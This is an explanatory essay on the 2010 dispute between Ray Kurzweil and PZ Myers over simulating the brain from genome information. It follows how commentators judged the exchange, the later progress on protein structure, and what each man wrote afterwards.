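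Engineers have built very capable AI without reverse-engineering the brain. Artificial neural networks borrow a few general ideas from biology, but *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) describes modern AI designs as fundamentally different from brains. This is consistent with Kurzweil's August talk, in which he said that reverse-engineering the brain would help in building intelligent machines but was not strictly necessary.

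### Myers's forecast about proteins

Myers correctly predicted that by 2020 no computer would be able to work out all of a protein's functions from its sequence, and none can in 2026 either. The prediction was safe because a complete description would have to cover every kind of cell in which the protein occurs.

Predicting a protein's folded shape, which Myers had called an unsolved problem, has gone much better. In November 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. By 2022 DeepMind had released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. A biologist can now look up the likely shape of RHEB but still needs experiments to learn what it does in a growing neuron.

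Myers thought a simulation would have to start from this kind of knowledge. The Berkeley group's fly model responded to sugar without simulating any proteins. It used only the wiring, the strength of each connection, and whether each connection excites or inhibits the next neuron. A model that also learned or responded to hormones might well need more of the chemistry Myers had in mind.

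## How did others judge the exchange, and where was it left?

Most people who wrote about the exchange already had a settled opinion of Kurzweil, and his reply changed what they argued about but few of their conclusions. Before he replied on 20 August, they had little more than a news report and Myers's attack on it. Afterwards they had Kurzweil's own account of the estimate, and had to decide whether it was any better than the version Myers had attacked.

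### Before Kurzweil's reply

Gizmodo published both sides within days, first carrying the Wired report and then reprinting Myers's attack. Its editors told readers that, personal attacks aside, "he makes some strong points", but didn't say which ones.

John Rennie, a former editor in chief of Scientific American, admired Kurzweil as an inventor but doubted his forecasts. He endorsed Myers's case against the sentence about the genome and traced the error to the popular metaphor of DNA as a blueprint. He was almost as annoyed with Wired, writing that Kurzweil's prediction that people would upload their minds into computers was too old to be news and that nothing had happened lately to bring it closer. He also distrusted any figure for the brain's computing power, because nobody yet understood how nervous systems work. His distrust was fair, since the Wired report's figure for speed now looks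 far too low. On the genome, Rennie relied on Myers and added no new argument. He promised to say more about Kurzweil's record as a forecaster, and did so later that year in the IEEE Spectrum article on Kurzweil's "slippery futurism".

Aaron Saenz, who had heard the talk and was sympathetic to Kurzweil, called the attack unfair, according to the science blogging site Science 2.0, because Myers had worked from an attendee's summary. Saenz said the summary contained misquotations and generalisations. This is a good defence on the date and on the supposed recipe for building a brain from DNA, but not on the estimate, which Kurzweil did make.

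Before Kurzweil explained what he had meant, a commenter on an online forum about rationality and AI, where many members shared Kurzweil's interests, wrote that Myers had misread a second-hand quotation. The commenter thought Kurzweil expected models of the brain to come from better imaging, and had mentioned the genome only to show that the brain has a limited number of kinds of component. The commenter later noted that Kurzweil had replied in much the same way.

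George Dvorsky, another sympathiser, read Kurzweil differently. He was a transhumanist, someone who wants people to use technology to overcome their biological limits, and he thought reverse-engineering the brain was the right way to build a machine as intelligent as a person. He wrote about the quarrel on the day of Myers's attack and again on 21 August, in *Making brains* (2010). In the first post he pointed out that Kurzweil had said two decades, and told Myers to "lose the ad hominem". He also called it irrefutable that the genome contains the information needed to build a brain, and expected our DNA to guide the work of emulating one "to a considerable extent". Three days after that post, Kurzweil said that studying the genome was not even part of his strategy. In trying to defend Kurzweil, Dvorsky had endorsed something close to the method Kurzweil then disowned, which makes Myers's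 misreading look more forgivable.

In his first post, Dvorsky called the date "ridiculously optimistic" and guessed that researchers would model a human brain between 2075 and 2100. Four days later he guessed 50 to 75 years, or 2060 to 2085, which was 15 years earlier than his first range. He cheerfully admitted that he had no real basis for the new guess.

### After the reply

At The NESS, the neurologist Steven Novella agreed more with Myers, because he thought Kurzweil misunderstood how brains develop. But he also found Myers too harsh, and unwilling to credit Kurzweil for being right about the acceleration of some technologies. He described Kurzweil as a mix of interesting insights and flaws that "border on crankery", and would not casually dismiss him. Novella expected researchers to eventually build an artificial brain, but would not guess when.

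Novella advised Kurzweil to check his ideas with neuroscientists. But according to the Wired report, at least one neuroscientist, Terrence Sejnowski, agreed with Kurzweil that a million lines of code might be enough. Myers had written that he was very disappointed in Sejnowski "for going along with that nonsense". Neither Novella nor Myers considered that Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist, might have had his own reasons for agreeing.

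Greg Fish, who writes Weird Things, was more hostile. He had already published one rebuttal of the forecast and regarded Kurzweil's exponential curves as numerology. He accepted that the press had probably garbled the talk, saying that tech blogs like Gizmodo were notorious for this, but he thought that moving the date from 2020 to 2030 hardly helped. In an addendum on 24 August, he corrected his figure for the size of the genome but kept his conclusion, and asked why Kurzweil would "even bother with DNA at all" if he didn't mean to derive a brain from it. Kurzweil had already explained, in the reply Fish was criticising, that he was using DNA to measure how complicated the brain's design is.

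Fish also accused Kurzweil of planning to ignore the repeated parts of the genome and the brain. A writer at Science 2.0, who called the quarrel a pissing contest, thought Kurzweil believed that repeated sequences were unimportant. Both misunderstood lossless compression, which discards no information. But their criticism was close to a real problem, because Kurzweil could get down to 50 million bytes only by leaving out most of the DNA, which was roughly what they accused him of doing.

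Kurzweil's defenders focused on what he had said and how Myers had treated him. Brian Wang, a technology blogger who had attended the talk, said that Myers had misrepresented it. The blogger Al Fin declared that neither man understood the brain, though the passages quoted in Futurismic's *Singularity slapfight* (2010) mostly attack Myers. Al Fin thought Myers had got stuck objecting to his own misconceptions, and that "kook" was a silly word for an inventor with Kurzweil's achievements. In Al Fin's view, Kurzweil wanted a machine that used concepts learned from brains without copying them down to their proteins. This describes Kurzweil's reply reasonably well but omits the full simulation he had promised before the talk.

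On the forum about rationality, members disagreed about the estimate itself. Several thought Kurzweil was right that the genome limits the information in the brain's innate design, and that Myers didn't understand information theory. Others said the limit was of little use because nobody knew how hard it would be to translate that information into software. One member who agreed with Kurzweil about the information was inclined to trust Myers, as a specialist in development, that the timeline was absurd. Of the opinions people offered that month, this combination of views looks the soundest today.

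A much larger crowd argued about it on Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers. Myers's first post drew 830 comments there. Kurzweil's answer, posted there as *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers*, drew 238, so his correction probably reached far fewer people than the attack. One reader accused Myers of using insults to attract visitors to his blog. Another complained that he could find video only of earlier summits, not of the talk, and told Kurzweil to publish his speeches if he wanted people to discuss them fairly. The Science 2.0 writer who reported the reply directed readers to a recording of the June talk instead.

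One Slashdot commenter offered a better analogy than Myers's processor. A web page can display a large photograph with only a few hundred bytes of code, because the code merely names the file that holds the picture. In the same way, the commenter wrote, the genome can be compact because it draws on a huge amount of outside information, and it can build a body only inside another human body. If this were right, the size of the genome would not indicate the size of the design. But the mother's body, like the contents of the egg, is mostly the product of a human genome, which Kurzweil had already counted.

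### How the exchange ended

Shortly after his rebuttal of 21 August, Myers linked to two other critics, one of them Rennie, and signed off with "Now run along, little obsessive Kurzweilians". He added that many other blogs derided their hero and needed their rebuttals too. The writer at Futurismic, who quoted the sign-off two days later, took it for a withdrawal. He wrote that it smacked of "this is beneath me", or possibly of "can't win, won't fight", and that Myers had never backed off so easily over atheism or Darwin. In an earlier post, also on Futurismic's *Singularity slapfight* archive page, the writer had called himself a fellow traveller of transhumanism and declined to take sides, saying he didn't know enough computer science or biology.

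Myers answered his critics in the addendum and then answered Kurzweil in the rebuttal, where he listed four counterarguments. Kurzweil left that last argument unanswered, so it would be wrong to say that Myers withdrew. Both men had said that the quarrel was hardly worth their time. Kurzweil began his reply by saying that most of Myers's comments "do not deserve a response", and Myers began his by calling it "kind of pointless to reply again".

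Two readers of Futurismic suggested more ordinary reasons for Myers's silence. One pointed out that it was the first week of term, and the other that Myers had just learned he needed heart surgery. In *A Fistful of Stents*, Myers (2010) described his unexpected hospital stay. He had feared open-heart surgery, but his doctors used stents instead, small tubes that hold an artery open. He told his readers to expect little blogging while he rested and caught up on other work. His illness may well explain why he wrote nothing more about Kurzweil in the following weeks, but it hardly explains the tone of the sign-off.

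Neither man seems to have answered the other directly again. Dvorsky used the attention to introduce readers to less famous writers on the Singularity, the point at which Kurzweil expects machine intelligence to transform human life. Futurismic's *It's a shame about Ray* approved, on the grounds that the idea deserved attention even from cynics.

### What the two men wrote later

Kurzweil kept using the genome argument, which was already several years old. He had written in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, his May 2006 answer to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, that we can work out how complex the brain's design is "because the design is contained in the genome". The sentence in Wired that Myers called utterly false is almost word for word the same, so the reporter probably paraphrased Kurzweil accurately. In the 2006 essay, Kurzweil also estimated the compressed genome at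 30 to 100 million bytes and called the brain's design about a billion times simpler than the brain itself.

Kurzweil used the argument again in October 2011, after the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves had argued that the Singularity was not near. Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, began much as he had with Myers, by complaining about his critic's reading. He wrote that Allen had borrowed the title of Kurzweil's 2005 book but appeared not to have read it. He then repeated his 2010 estimate, with the same figures, and addressed two objections that his reply to Myers had passed over. He said that the chemical controls on gene expression add little to the total. He conceded that experience adds a great deal, but said that AI systems can learn from experience too.

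In the same essay Kurzweil denied wanting to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding how it processes information. The economist Robin Hanson picked out this passage in *Kurzweil Rejects Ems* on Overcoming Bias (an "em" is an emulated brain). Kurzweil wrote that researchers would first have to learn how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect, and could then use that knowledge to design intelligent systems. This states his milder goal more clearly than anything in the exchange with Myers, and if he had said this in August 2010, Myers would have had less reason to think he was promising a complete simulation.

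In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), Kurzweil again gave the range of 30 to 100 million bytes. He reduced the number of pattern-recognition modules in the cortex from about a billion to 300 million, each with roughly 100 neurons, as he explained to O'Keefe. That makes 30 billion neurons, about three times the number that Shuvaev and colleagues use for the human cortex. The revision barely changes the estimate of complexity, which hardly depends on how many copies of the module there are, and it doesn't answer Novella's objection about their connections.

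By 2024 Kurzweil's main forecast no longer depended on copying the brain. In its summary of *The Singularity Is Nearer*, the publisher says AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the decade and people will connect their brains directly to it by 2045. The first date is about the same as the one he gave in 2010 for a simulated brain.

Myers, who had mocked the Singularity in February 2009, returned to brain simulation in July 2012 in a Pharyngula post called *And Everyone Gets a Robot Pony!* He criticized the idea of scanning a person's brain and running the copy on a computer. Drawing on his own work with zebrafish, he argued that even their tiny brains begin to deteriorate before preserving chemicals can fix them in place, so a scan would never capture a brain exactly as it was in life. This is an objection to copying a particular person, which Kurzweil's estimate of the innate design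 did not cover.
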